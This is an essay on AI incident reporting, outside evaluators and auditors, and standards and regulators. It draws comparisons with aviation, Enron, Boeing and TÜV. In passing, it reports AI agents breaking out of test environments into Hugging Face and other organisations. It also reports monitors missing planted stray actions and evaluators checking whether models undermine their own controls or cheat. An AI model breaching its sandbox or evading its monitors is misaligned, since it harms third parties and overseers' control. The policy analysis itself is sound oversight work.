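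Axios reported that the United States also announced a channel with China for AI incidents on 25 September, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. A further exchange was due by November. Each government can pass on only what it knows, so the channel's value will depend on how much each learns from its own country's developers.

Australia ordered an urgent review of the Medicare case. According to The Guardian, whose report UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents* summarises, the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. They include considering compulsory reports, within set times, of misbehaviour by models and cyber incidents involving autonomous agents. The government will also consider requiring AI companies to:

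- maintain safety controls throughout development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks;
- notify the government promptly of incidents;
- allow independent assessments of their models;
- publish their safety frameworks;
- respond to changes in standards and rules.

Another recommendation is to examine penalties for gross non-compliance and a new criminal offence of failing to prevent harm. The offence could apply to a developer that failed to take reasonable precautions and whose model then caused harm. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said work on the recommendations had begun, but under many of them the government would only have to consider new laws.

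### Two models from aviation

In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United then warned its pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation. A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic who makes a mistake or notices a danger can send NASA a report. NASA's analysts may call the person with questions. They then remove identifying details, alert whoever can deal with an urgent hazard, and add the report to a public database. The FAA does not use these reports to punish people. It also waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if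 the person reported it within ten days and has a clean recent record. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes.

The system depends on trust. The FAA had first tried to collect reports itself, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, whereas NASA could not punish them. Pilots also have a personal interest in reporting dangers because they are on board. Many airlines fly the same aircraft to the same airports, so thousands of others can learn from one crew's mistake.

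AI lacks several of these conditions. A company usually discovers a near miss by using software to read its transcripts, and an engineer who wants to report it has more to fear from the company than from a regulator. The EU's AI Office has opened an anonymous channel for such people (Help Net Security, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026). California's law also protects whistleblowers, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who is eligible.

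Reports are also hard to anonymize because there are so few frontier developers. Readers could easily guess whose agents had broken into Hugging Face. American developers also have no clear equivalent of NASA to report to. Their voluntary reports would go to agencies that include an intelligence service, and the White House task force expects companies to cooperate fully with law enforcement.

A different body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates aviation accidents in the United States. The board establishes the probable cause, publishes its evidence and recommends changes. It does not make or enforce aviation rules, so it can criticize the FAA without criticizing its own work. The FAA must respond to its recommendations within 90 days but does not have to accept them. Airlines and manufacturers supply technical experts, not lawyers, to the investigations, and the board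 reaches its own conclusions.

The board works because it has legal power to obtain evidence, and because airliners carry recorders built to survive a crash. AI investigators usually need the developer's permission to obtain evidence. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI chose which period METR and Redwood Research could study. Anthropic later gave METR broader terms for investigating Anthropic's own incidents. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information. The agreement lasts eight weeks, and both sides must agree to extend it.

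Outsiders without such an agreement can only ask for information. Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress sent a letter asking again whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed unusual network traffic before 23 July, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the logs. Anthropic's first reply had not addressed this question. An investigation board with the power to demand records would not depend on the company's willingness to answer.

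Such a board would have to work faster than its aviation counterpart, which often takes more than a year to finish a major investigation. By then an AI developer may have replaced the model several times. The aviation board usually publishes preliminary facts within about a month, and that practice would be more useful here.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published on 18 September 2026, points out that the public learned of the summer's incidents from independent researchers, companies and government evaluators, even though several jurisdictions already had compulsory reporting. It recommends that policymakers:

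1. Make companies report near misses.
2. Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever is responsible for it.
5. Specify what data developers must preserve.
6. Encourage early and candid reports by piloting safe harbours, which protect companies from some legal consequences of reporting.
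7. Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

Near-miss reporting might have made the greatest difference in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI's agents got online on 26 May, more than six weeks before the break-in. If OpenAI had had to report this, someone outside the company could have asked how it was securing its package server. A reporting rule that covered training and evaluation would also settle much of the European dispute about whether the law applies to a model still being tested.

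The main drawback of incident reporting is the number of reports. Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 evaluation runs to find its three July incidents, according to Hardwareluxx. If just 1% of those runs had contained a reportable near miss, that review alone would have produced more than 1,400 reports. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, favour combining compulsory and voluntary reporting. A regulator could similarly require immediate reports of escapes onto the internet and a monthly count of less serious events, such as blocked attempts.

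The last recommendation covers what happens after the investigation, where current rules are weak. GovAI notes that the EU does not require developers to routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry. Trajectory Labs' package store, for example, had a weakness that OpenAI had already described. A regulator could send each evaluator a short warning about such a weakness and ask it to confirm that it has checked its own systems.

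### Candour and liability

A candid report reveals what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it. Hoefer observes that these facts could be as useful to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. A cautious company lawyer could easily conclude that the next report should contain less. A nonprofit has already sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, though OpenAI says the case has no merit. After Anthropic reported the incidents it had found, the White House task force described them as "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government and other systems.

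*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protecting developers from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also proposes a financial incentive, in which developers would make a payment in advance and get it back in stages if they participated in good faith.

The objection to broad protection is that it would hurt victims. Hugging Face needed to know how the agents got in so that it could close the gaps. If reporting gave OpenAI immunity, Hugging Face might learn what happened but lose any chance of compensation. Victims already can't be sure the law will help them. Fischer and Presta explain that the main American hacking statute requires proof of intentional access, which is hard to show when an agent acts on its own.

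Companies have also disclosed many incidents without legal protection, so not every report requires it. But Google took nearly two months to tell the public that Gemini had entered three companies' systems, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Legal protection might have made Google more forthcoming, but so might a compulsory deadline.

Aviation offers a compromise. NASA's system protects people who report mistakes but not those involved in accidents or crimes. After an accident, American law keeps the safety board's conclusions about the cause out of lawsuits for damages but lets the parties use the facts the board collected. An AI law could waive fines for near misses that a company reports on time and prevent plaintiffs from using the company's analysis of their causes as an admission of fault. Victims and prosecutors could still obtain the logs, transcripts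 and timeline. A company would lose these protections if it reported late or concealed evidence.

Under a three-day deadline, OpenAI would have lost protection because it waited a month to tell Australia, and Anthropic would have lost it because it took nine days to tell the Philadelphia police. The rule would give both companies a reason to send a short report first and finish their analysis later. The rule would be harder to apply to the analysis itself, because when investigators use an AI model to pick out suspicious transcripts, their selection is partly a record of what happened and partly a judgement about it. Courts would need access to the full set of transcripts, which is another reason to specify what developers must preserve.

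Even then, somebody has to decide whether a company has reported in good faith, and a regulator that sees only the reports cannot tell which incidents are missing.

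## Outside evaluators and auditors

A company that leaves an incident out of its reports usually still has the logs, and an outsider who could search them without depending on the company's goodwill could find the incident. Developers have let outsiders test their models for years, mostly just before a release, but in September 2026 several of their chief executives called for outside evaluators to work inside the companies.

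### Testing a model, checking a claim, auditing a company

"Independent evaluation" covers three different jobs, and the break-in at Hugging Face shows how they differ. Someone testing the model would have given the agents impossible tasks and watched whether they tried to get around the barriers. Someone checking OpenAI's belief that the agents had no internet access would have examined the package server that all of them could reach. A company auditor would have asked what staff do when a monitor raises an alarm, and might have learned that responders could let the test continue, as they did on 27 June.

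Most outside work has been testing. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let other organisations test early versions of its models, and for GPT-5 these organisations examined long autonomous tasks, deception, laboratory planning and hacking. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as both verifying a developer's safety and security claims and comparing its systems and practices with relevant standards, using information that the public cannot see. The audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction, and would include models that only the company's staff use. Several of the paper's contributors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would be obvious candidates to carry out these audits, so they have an interest in the demand for them.

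### An audit from start to finish

Suppose the email company claims that it restores the previous version within a day whenever its monitor counts seven stray messages in a day. A large customer wants to know if this is true, and an auditor agrees to find out.

The auditor and the company first agree on the scope: the rollback rule over the past six months, including how staff handled the alarms. The auditor can widen the scope if something related looks wrong. The auditor then needs access to the original logs, because a summary could leave out days that reflect badly on the company. The auditor also needs records of which version was running when, and private interviews with the people on call.

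The logs show 12 days on which the count reached seven, and the company restored the old version in time on ten of them. The auditor also plants 20 stray messages in dummy accounts, and the monitor catches 14. If the monitor does equally well on real messages, about ten have gone out by the time it counts seven, so the company acts later than it thinks even when it follows its rule. The draft finding is that the company broke the rule twice and that its monitor misses about 30% of stray messages.

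The company responds with proof that the messages on one of the two days came from its own testers, so the auditor removes that day, leaving one breach in 11. The company also argues that the remaining breach did no harm, which may be true but doesn't change the finding. Brundage and colleagues want companies to be able to correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. The board gets the whole report, and the public gets a version without customers' details. The auditor also states in the report when it will expire, because nobody should rely on the 30% figure once the company replaces its monitor.

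### How much an audit can rule out

In this example, the auditor trusted that the company had not doctored the logs. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can see how much an auditor took on trust.

| Level | Access and time | What the auditor can conclude | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A time-limited look at a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | Whether that system has the claimed properties, provided the information is right | The best of current practice, and the proposed minimum for frontier AI |
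| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and less reliance on the company's statements | How well the company manages its risks as a whole, though it could still have hidden something important | The near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems and processes, with fewer assumptions | More than AAL-2, but still not that the company has hidden nothing important | Not yet feasible |
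| AAL-4 | Continuous checking that would withstand an attempt to deceive the auditor | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything significant | Not yet feasible |

The step from AAL-2 to AAL-4 is large. To rule out deception, the email company's auditor would have to show that no second copy of the agent was running without a monitor. A frontier developer's auditor would probably have to account for what all of the developer's computers are doing, without learning secrets unrelated to safety. Brundage and colleagues recommend research and trials to make this possible.

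Even AAL-1 requires more than questioning a model and reading its answers. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Apollo Research and researchers from several universities argued that auditors also need to look inside the model, because doing so gives them more confidence in a claim that the model is safe.

### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026, in the essay that called for slower development, Dario Amodei proposed that developers embed outside evaluators. Embedded evaluators work inside a developer with continuing access to its models, data and staff. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Anthropic's evaluators would get access comparable to that of its own risk teams and could publish what they found. Anthropic could redact sensitive, privileged or proprietary information, but could not remove a finding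 because it was unfavourable. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access".

Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They set five conditions:

1. Evaluators have full editorial control. Developers do not own them, do no other significant business with them, and do not make any payment depend on the findings.
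2. Each developer embeds several organisations with different expertise and lets them disagree in public.
3. Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak to the board directly. Redactions are time-limited and protect only critical interests, such as security and privacy.
4. Developers do not retaliate, for example with lawsuits, and evaluators can count on their funding after an unflattering report.
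5. Evaluators get the same access as highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff.

OpenAI published its own principles on 22 September. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), the company wanted outsiders to examine whether its training rewards deception, whether its safeguards survive attacks, and whether its teams followed the conditions in their safety cases. Developers would get time to fix problems before publication.

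OpenAI had already tried a small version. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to study OpenAI's monitoring system. This review found the weaknesses described earlier. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but somebody accompanied them on site, and the OpenAI laptops and other devices they used never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it removed.

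### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The table draws on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the passages of OpenAI's post quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

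| Assessor | What it will examine | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether their reasoning would reveal it | Six people for four months, with selected models, intermediate versions, training data and monitoring records |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including what the company's own tests missed | Samples of intermediate versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
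| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety case documents |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers find and fix faults | Researchers working inside OpenAI with Goodfire's own software |

Transluce, Apollo Research and METR come close to having the editorial control the forum asked for. Transluce controls its report, and Apollo Research will publish two reports with its own conclusions. METR can decide what to look for and how, but only within the one training run. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

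Transluce accepts no money from OpenAI, but OpenAI supplies it with computing, devices and desks. Goodfire's role looks like contract work to thezvi, who also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down, which counts in its favour, but an assessor that might be bought by the company it assesses has a conflict of interest that the forum's first condition was meant to prevent.

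All the agreements fall short on access, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant further requests. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that Apollo Research can examine only agreed models, periods and questions, and can speak only to employees whom OpenAI has authorised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, points out that none of the four evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages. She considers interviews important because employees tell evaluators what they are missing. OpenAI replies that evaluators may ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

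OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property "and other non-public information" from what it publishes. This is much broader than the forum's exception for critical interests, because nearly everything an embedded assessor sees is non-public. Apollo Research may have to withhold evidence behind its conclusions, but not merely because the evidence is unfavourable. It can publish something an employee said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. Transluce and Apollo Research may both tell readers how such limits affected their conclusions, which METR and Redwood Research could not do in the summer.

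The most serious restriction is that Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This rule would prevent it from publishing results about the unreleased research model that took part in the attack on Hugging Face, or about GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI cancelled before releasing it to customers. Transluce can give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and take disagreements there, so someone other than the managers will know about them.

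Having four organisations nominally meets the second condition, but each examines a different question, so readers will rarely see two of them disagree on the same one. The fourth condition, protection from retaliation, is the hardest to judge before somebody publishes a damaging report. thezvi reports that OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration, and worries that this will make the remaining staff cautious. All three regard the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise.

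Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on so much of it. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support much of the criticism. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's assessment is narrower than the one METR proposed in October. thezvi still welcomes the work, since OpenAI accepted it voluntarily, and hopes the trials will lead to something stronger.

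The agreements go well beyond the four days that SecureBio had with Astra. Their main gap is that none of the four assessors will check in this phase whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, although its September principles invited outsiders to do so. Transluce and OpenAI intend to run a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would cover how test results affect release decisions. Until then, the assessors have some of the non-public information that AAL-2 requires, but they are not doing the company-wide examination it also requires.

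### Government testing institutes

Government institutes don't depend on developers for funding, but they may still need a developer's permission to test its models. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, test OpenAI's models under voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes work on safeguards against biological misuse and on product security. CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Its testers first thought the product's security design made the flaws useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computers the agent was using and pose as the user on other websites.

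The British institute tests models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and tests how well their safeguards hold. It also publishes results in a form readers can use. For example, its report on Astra's attacks on outside targets gave the number of runs and the result of a second test with clearer instructions. Its evaluation software, Inspect, is free, so other people can repeat much of its work. The institute is not a regulator and does not certify models as safe, so it informs a developer's decision but cannot block it.

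The American centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is in a weaker position. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Its director was hired and fired within days in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute has been acting director since. The centre has stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems perform, and Congress began asking why in August.

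Two former officials told the Associated Press, anonymously, that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials will soften or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, and a well-funded centre that published nothing could still help developers fix faults, as the centre did with ChatGPT Agent. But customers and other researchers could not check what it had found or whether anyone had acted on it.

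### Enron, Boeing and the boiler inspectors

Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms when its client Enron, an energy company, collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. The year before, Andersen had earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other services. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, conclude that Andersen ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client. Andersen already had access to Enron's books, so more access would not have solved the problem.

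The United States responded by barring auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and by creating a board that inspects auditors and can punish them. Companies still pay for their own audits. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also want waiting periods before people move between developers and auditors. OpenAI's protocols include such periods.

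Boeing's 737 MAX shows the risk of having a company's own employees check its work. The FAA lets some employees of aircraft makers approve designs on its behalf, because it has too few engineers to examine everything and the makers know their aircraft best. After two crashes that killed 346 people, a U.S. House committee found that Boeing had withheld crucial information about the flight-control software from the FAA. It also cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents who approved designs for the FAA reported undue pressure. Congress later required the FAA to approve each of these employees individually and forbade companies to interfere with them.

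Embedded evaluators have a different employer from the people whose work they judge, which is an improvement on Boeing's arrangement, but they share an office with them. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors who join the staff for Friday drinks soon find it hard to criticise their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called embedding "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". The obvious remedy is to rotate the evaluators, though each new team needs time to learn the company's systems.

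Germany's inspection associations, known as TÜV, are a more encouraging precedent. Koivula and Tlaie trace them to 1865, when a boiler exploded at a brewery and killed one person. More than 20 business owners then founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. An insurer that passes a bad boiler may have to pay for the explosion, so it has a reason to inspect carefully. Koivula and Tlaie doubt that AI insurance can easily create the same incentive, since an AI disaster might strike everywhere at once.

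TÜV Rheinland approved the quality controls of a French company that was secretly filling breast implants with industrial silicone. Its inspectors announced their visits, and the company hid the evidence before they arrived. An AI auditor could miss a similar deception if shown only the models and time periods that the developer selects.

### Who should pay

If developers pay the assessors they choose, an assessor that finds too many problems may lose its next contract. Charitable funding avoids this, but Koivula and Tlaie consider it too small and unpredictable to support a profession. They propose that developers pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund run by an independent nonprofit. The fund would choose and pay each assessor. At 2025 spending levels, the leading companies would each have contributed about $10 million to $50 million a year. The smallest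 of these contributions would equal CAISSI's whole budget.

Pollution control provides good evidence for this kind of arrangement. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally hire their own environmental auditors. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly chose some factories, assigned auditors to them at random, paid the auditors from a central pool and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their emissions. The researchers changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show how much the central payment contributed.

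This would be harder to do for AI because few people could recheck a judgement about a model's hidden aims, whereas anyone with the right instrument can measure smoke again. There are also too few qualified assessors for a fund to choose at random from a long list. The fund would be voluntary, so a developer that disliked its choices could stop paying. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, help set it up, which would leave the companies with influence at the start, when someone decides who counts as qualified.

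### Access is not evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that the access developers have promised produces useful results. Chiodo similarly says that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need to talk to people. AI can do some of the reading, but Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who used it on the Hugging Face transcripts, later wrote that its analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

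Assessors can work out what access they need from the claim they are testing. Apollo Research will examine four claims, one of which is that OpenAI's models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A single confirmed attempt would refute it. To support it, Apollo Research would need to know how much of the internal activity was monitored and how many planted attempts the monitors catch. If OpenAI restricts the assessment to certain models and months, a finding of no attempts applies only to those. An assessor who asks for the wider records and is refused still learns which part of the claim remains untested.

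Developers have reasons to refuse some requests. They worry that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals, and each additional person with access to a model's weights is someone they could be stolen from. Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees them can train its model to answer them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) treats these concerns as one problem and explores solutions based on cryptography and special hardware. For example, a sealed computer could run the evaluator's test on the developer's model and release only the score. That would suit a fixed test better than an open-ended investigation, in which the evaluator doesn't yet know what to look for. For investigations, evaluators can already work on site with the developer's devices, though this is a cruder solution.

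Delay is the other common objection. Apollo Research's four months are longer than the gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2. A developer would have to slow down considerably to wait for such a report before every release, or else receive a report on a model it had already replaced. Brundage and colleagues would divide the work by how fast the matters under review change. Auditors would examine those that change slowly, such as who can stop a release, at regular intervals. A new model or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and software would watch for daily changes. Evaluators who already knew the company's code and staff could then spend a short review on what was new in the model.

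## Standards and regulators

An auditor needs a rule to check a company against. The email company's auditor used the company's own rollback rule, so a company with a laxer rule would have found it easier to pass. A shared standard removes that advantage, and a law can require companies to meet it. But standards and laws take years to write and are hard to change afterwards, so they should also specify what would show that a rule is failing and who would then correct it.

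### From a practice to a duty

Suppose several developers start planting stray messages to learn how many their monitors catch. To turn this practice into an international standard, someone proposes it to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and ISO's member national standards bodies vote on whether to start. A working group of experts writes a draft, which the national bodies comment and vote on. ISO requires consensus, which it defines as the absence of sustained opposition on important points, so a standard can go ahead even if some members dislike it. The process typically takes about three years.

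Companies can choose whether to adopt the finished standard. Conformity assessment means checking whether a company that adopts the standard meets it. The company can declare that it does, let a customer check, or pay a certification body to check and issue a certificate.

A standard gains legal force when a law refers to it. California's SB 53 gives standards little force. It requires large developers to describe their approach to incorporating national and international standards into their safety frameworks, according to the legislature's summary in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a record of a later bill. A developer could apparently comply by explaining that it uses very few.

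The European Union gives standards more weight. Its AI Act sets general requirements and leaves the technical detail to European standards bodies. Once the European Commission accepts a standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, the standard is "harmonised", and authorities presume that a product that meets it also meets the matching part of the law. A company may comply in another way, but it must then show that its method is adequate. For most systems the Act calls high-risk, such as programs that screen job applicants, the company carries out the conformity assessment itself, so a vague standard would let it largely decide what its own product has to do to pass.

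### Certifying a company and testing a model

ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known AI standard, covers how an organisation manages AI. It requires the organisation to have a policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. The email company could earn a certificate by showing that it sets a target for stray messages, measures them and acts on the results. The certifier would not have to test the agent with hostile messages, and the standard sets no limit on the number of stray messages.

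Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025, and in 2026 its models broke into three outside organisations during tests. The certificate did not cover how a model behaves when a test environment has a security flaw, so the break-ins do not show that it was wrong. But a customer who took the certificate as evidence about the models would have misread it.

A standard for testing a model would have to specify how many independent trials a claim needs, how hard testers must try to bring out a dangerous ability, and what share of planted faults they must find. Some parts of such a standard exist. ISO's 24029 series describes ways to assess how robust a neural network is, and the evaluators' voluntary standard allows at least 20 business days for a test. The rest is harder to agree on. For example, estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differed widely depending on how METR counted cheating, and a standard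 would have to specify one way of counting it.

Companies need both types, since a good test is useless if nobody acts on the result, but the easier type may replace the harder one. California's SB 813 requires the state to let companies reuse earlier assessments, and Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* gives ISO 42001 as an example. Before an assessment can be reused, somebody must analyse what it left out, which for a management certificate would include every test of the model.

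### Europe's late standards

In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on ten topics, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. The two bodies missed the April 2025 deadline. They could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001, because it lets an organisation manage risks according to its own objectives, whereas the Act protects other people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A European draft on quality management reached public enquiry only in October 2025. That month the two bodies decided that a draft that did well in the enquiry could skip the final vote, and that small groups would finish the most delayed drafts. They aimed to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026.

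The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were to start in August 2026. Without standards, each company would have had to decide what the Act means by an "appropriate level of accuracy", and authorities in 27 countries might have disagreed with the company's interpretation and with one another. The EU therefore postponed the duties in a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), they now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that the EU already regulates.

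The Commission had first proposed to link the start of the duties to the completion of the standards, with those dates as the latest possible start. Fixed dates are better because many of the people who draft standards work for companies that will have to meet them, and under the first proposal those companies could have delayed their own duties by drafting slowly. If the standards are late again, the Commission can write its own technical specifications instead. The postponement still has a drawback, because job applicants rejected by a faulty hiring program have to wait another 16 months for the Act's protection.

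### What the EU can require, inspect and stop

The delay does not affect the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, which have applied to new models since August 2025. Developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Every developer must document its model, give companies that build on it information about its abilities and limits, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also test them, including with deliberate attacks, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Publishing a model under an open licence does not exempt its developer from these extra duties, as Arab 48 reported in its Arabic news article *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

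No harmonised standard existed for these models either, so independent experts wrote a Code of Practice, which the EU published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign still has to show in some other way that it meets its legal duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under that chapter, developers set out in advance which risks they would accept and, with some exceptions, bring in outside evaluators. Companies that could once drop such commitments at will now have to explain them to a regulator.

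The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. The table compares its powers with those of the two American states whose laws for frontier developers are most similar to each other.

| | Can require | Can inspect | Can stop or punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Documentation, and for the most advanced models also tests, risk reduction, incident reports and security | Information, staff (by interview) and the model itself | Restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
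| California, SB 53 | A published safety framework, reports on new models, and incident reports | Records that the Attorney General demands in an investigation | Fine up to $1 million per violation, with no power in the law to block a release |
| New York, RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much the same as California | Developers' reports, through a new office in the state's financial regulator | Fine up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |

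The EU's fine can exceed €15 million once a company's turnover passes €500 million, and could reach €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. That makes it much harder to treat as a cost of doing business than California's fine. But Edwin Weijdema, of the software company Veeam, told Help Net Security that he expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year. He thinks the greater risk to businesses is an order to stop using a system until someone can prove it complies.

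The AI Office can send a developer a binding request for information, stating its legal basis, purpose and deadline. If the answers are insufficient, the office can run its own evaluation of the model and then demand changes. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), a German news report, the Commission is building secure test environments for such evaluations and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI. It can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts, described in The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (2026). KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* reports that the office is adding 38 people, a modest number for monitoring companies from the United States to China.

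If a model's weights are public, a recall cannot reach the copies that other people hold. Victims also have limited access to the process. The public complaints tool does not accept complaints that a developer broke its duties for general-purpose models. A business that builds on the model can complain through a separate channel, and an insider can use the whistleblower channel, but a company hacked by somebody else's agent may not qualify for either.

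### California, New York and Illinois

SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. It must also send California summaries of its assessments of the risks from internal use of its models. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It sets no minimum level of safety for models, so a developer with a weak framework can comply fully.

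In September 2026 California passed two laws about the people who check such claims. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. From January 2029, anyone selling audits in California of a company's compliance with state AI law must register first. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or any subject they were responsible for at the same company in the previous 12 months. Each report must state the audit's limitations and how the company will remedy any deficiencies, and the auditor must keep it for ten years. SB 813 adds a higher, optional tier of "independent verification organisations" that have shown the state they can assess AI risks.

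Neither law requires a developer to get an audit. Despite its title, CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes a framework and a register, and a press release from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, calls SB 813 voluntary. The incentive to get an audit is that if somebody sues over harm from a model, the fact that the company had one under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case.

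Earlier versions of SB 813 would have rewarded companies much more. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, describes a version that gave developers civil immunity for harms caused by models that a private organisation had certified. Another version made courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the victim proved otherwise. Either would have made a certificate very valuable to developers and encouraged certifiers to compete by being lenient. The final wording lets a court ask what the audit tested.

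The legislature also narrowed the definition of an audit. California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysts described a version of SB 813 that covered assessments against an "advanced safety standard" as well as checks of compliance with state law. The enacted definition covers the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Since SB 53 largely requires a developer to follow its own framework, an auditor could find that a company had done so without assessing whether the framework was good enough.

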